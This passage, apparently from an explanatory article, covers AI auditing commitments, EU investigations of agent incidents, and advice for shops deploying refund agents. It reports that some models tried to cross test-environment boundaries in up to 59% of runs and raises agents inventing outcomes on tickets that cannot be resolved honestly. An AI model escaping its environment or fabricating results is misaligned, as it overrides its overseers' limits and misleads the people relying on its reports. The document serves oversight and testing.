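In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

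Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. The first auditors may therefore start work without an agreed standard to audit against, and each company could shape its own audit, much as a supplier chooses its SOC 2 scope. The commitments are also voluntary. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, questions whether the government's task force has the expertise for its job and notes that CISA has no visible part in it.

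The European Commission would differ from other outside assessors because a company can't withdraw the Commission's access at will. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, but it may not have jurisdiction over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

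### What a company that only deploys an agent can use

METR assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far more serious than a wrong £60 refund. A model could pose little catastrophic risk and still refund every customer who complains. No one assessing the developer has seen the shop's own set-up either. If a supplier offers METR's review as evidence that its refund agent is safe, the shop should treat it as evidence only about catastrophic risk.

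The assessments are still useful for choosing a model version. When Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that tempted them to cross the boundary of a test environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns against giving too much weight to the models' exact ranking, but the gap between 59% and zero is large enough to matter. The shop can ask which version its supplier uses and whether the developer has published anything about it since.

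It should also ask which safeguards come with the model. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, but a refund to the wrong person isn't a cyberattack, so those classifiers would probably let it through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, automatically checks risky actions, which would have stopped or redirected two of the three incidents. A refund agent built without Claude Code might not have that check.

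The shop could run tests based on these failures. For example, it could give the agent a ticket that can't be resolved honestly, such as a refund request for an order that doesn't exist, and see whether the agent stops or invents something. It could also ask the supplier to promise prompt notice if the model's developer discloses a serious flaw.

Before running any such test, the shop should check that its test environment is separate from its live systems. If a developer copies the agent's settings and forgets to replace the live payment key, the agent will send real money even though its instructions describe the payments as simulated. An ordinary security auditor could find that key in a few minutes if the shop included the test environment in the audit.
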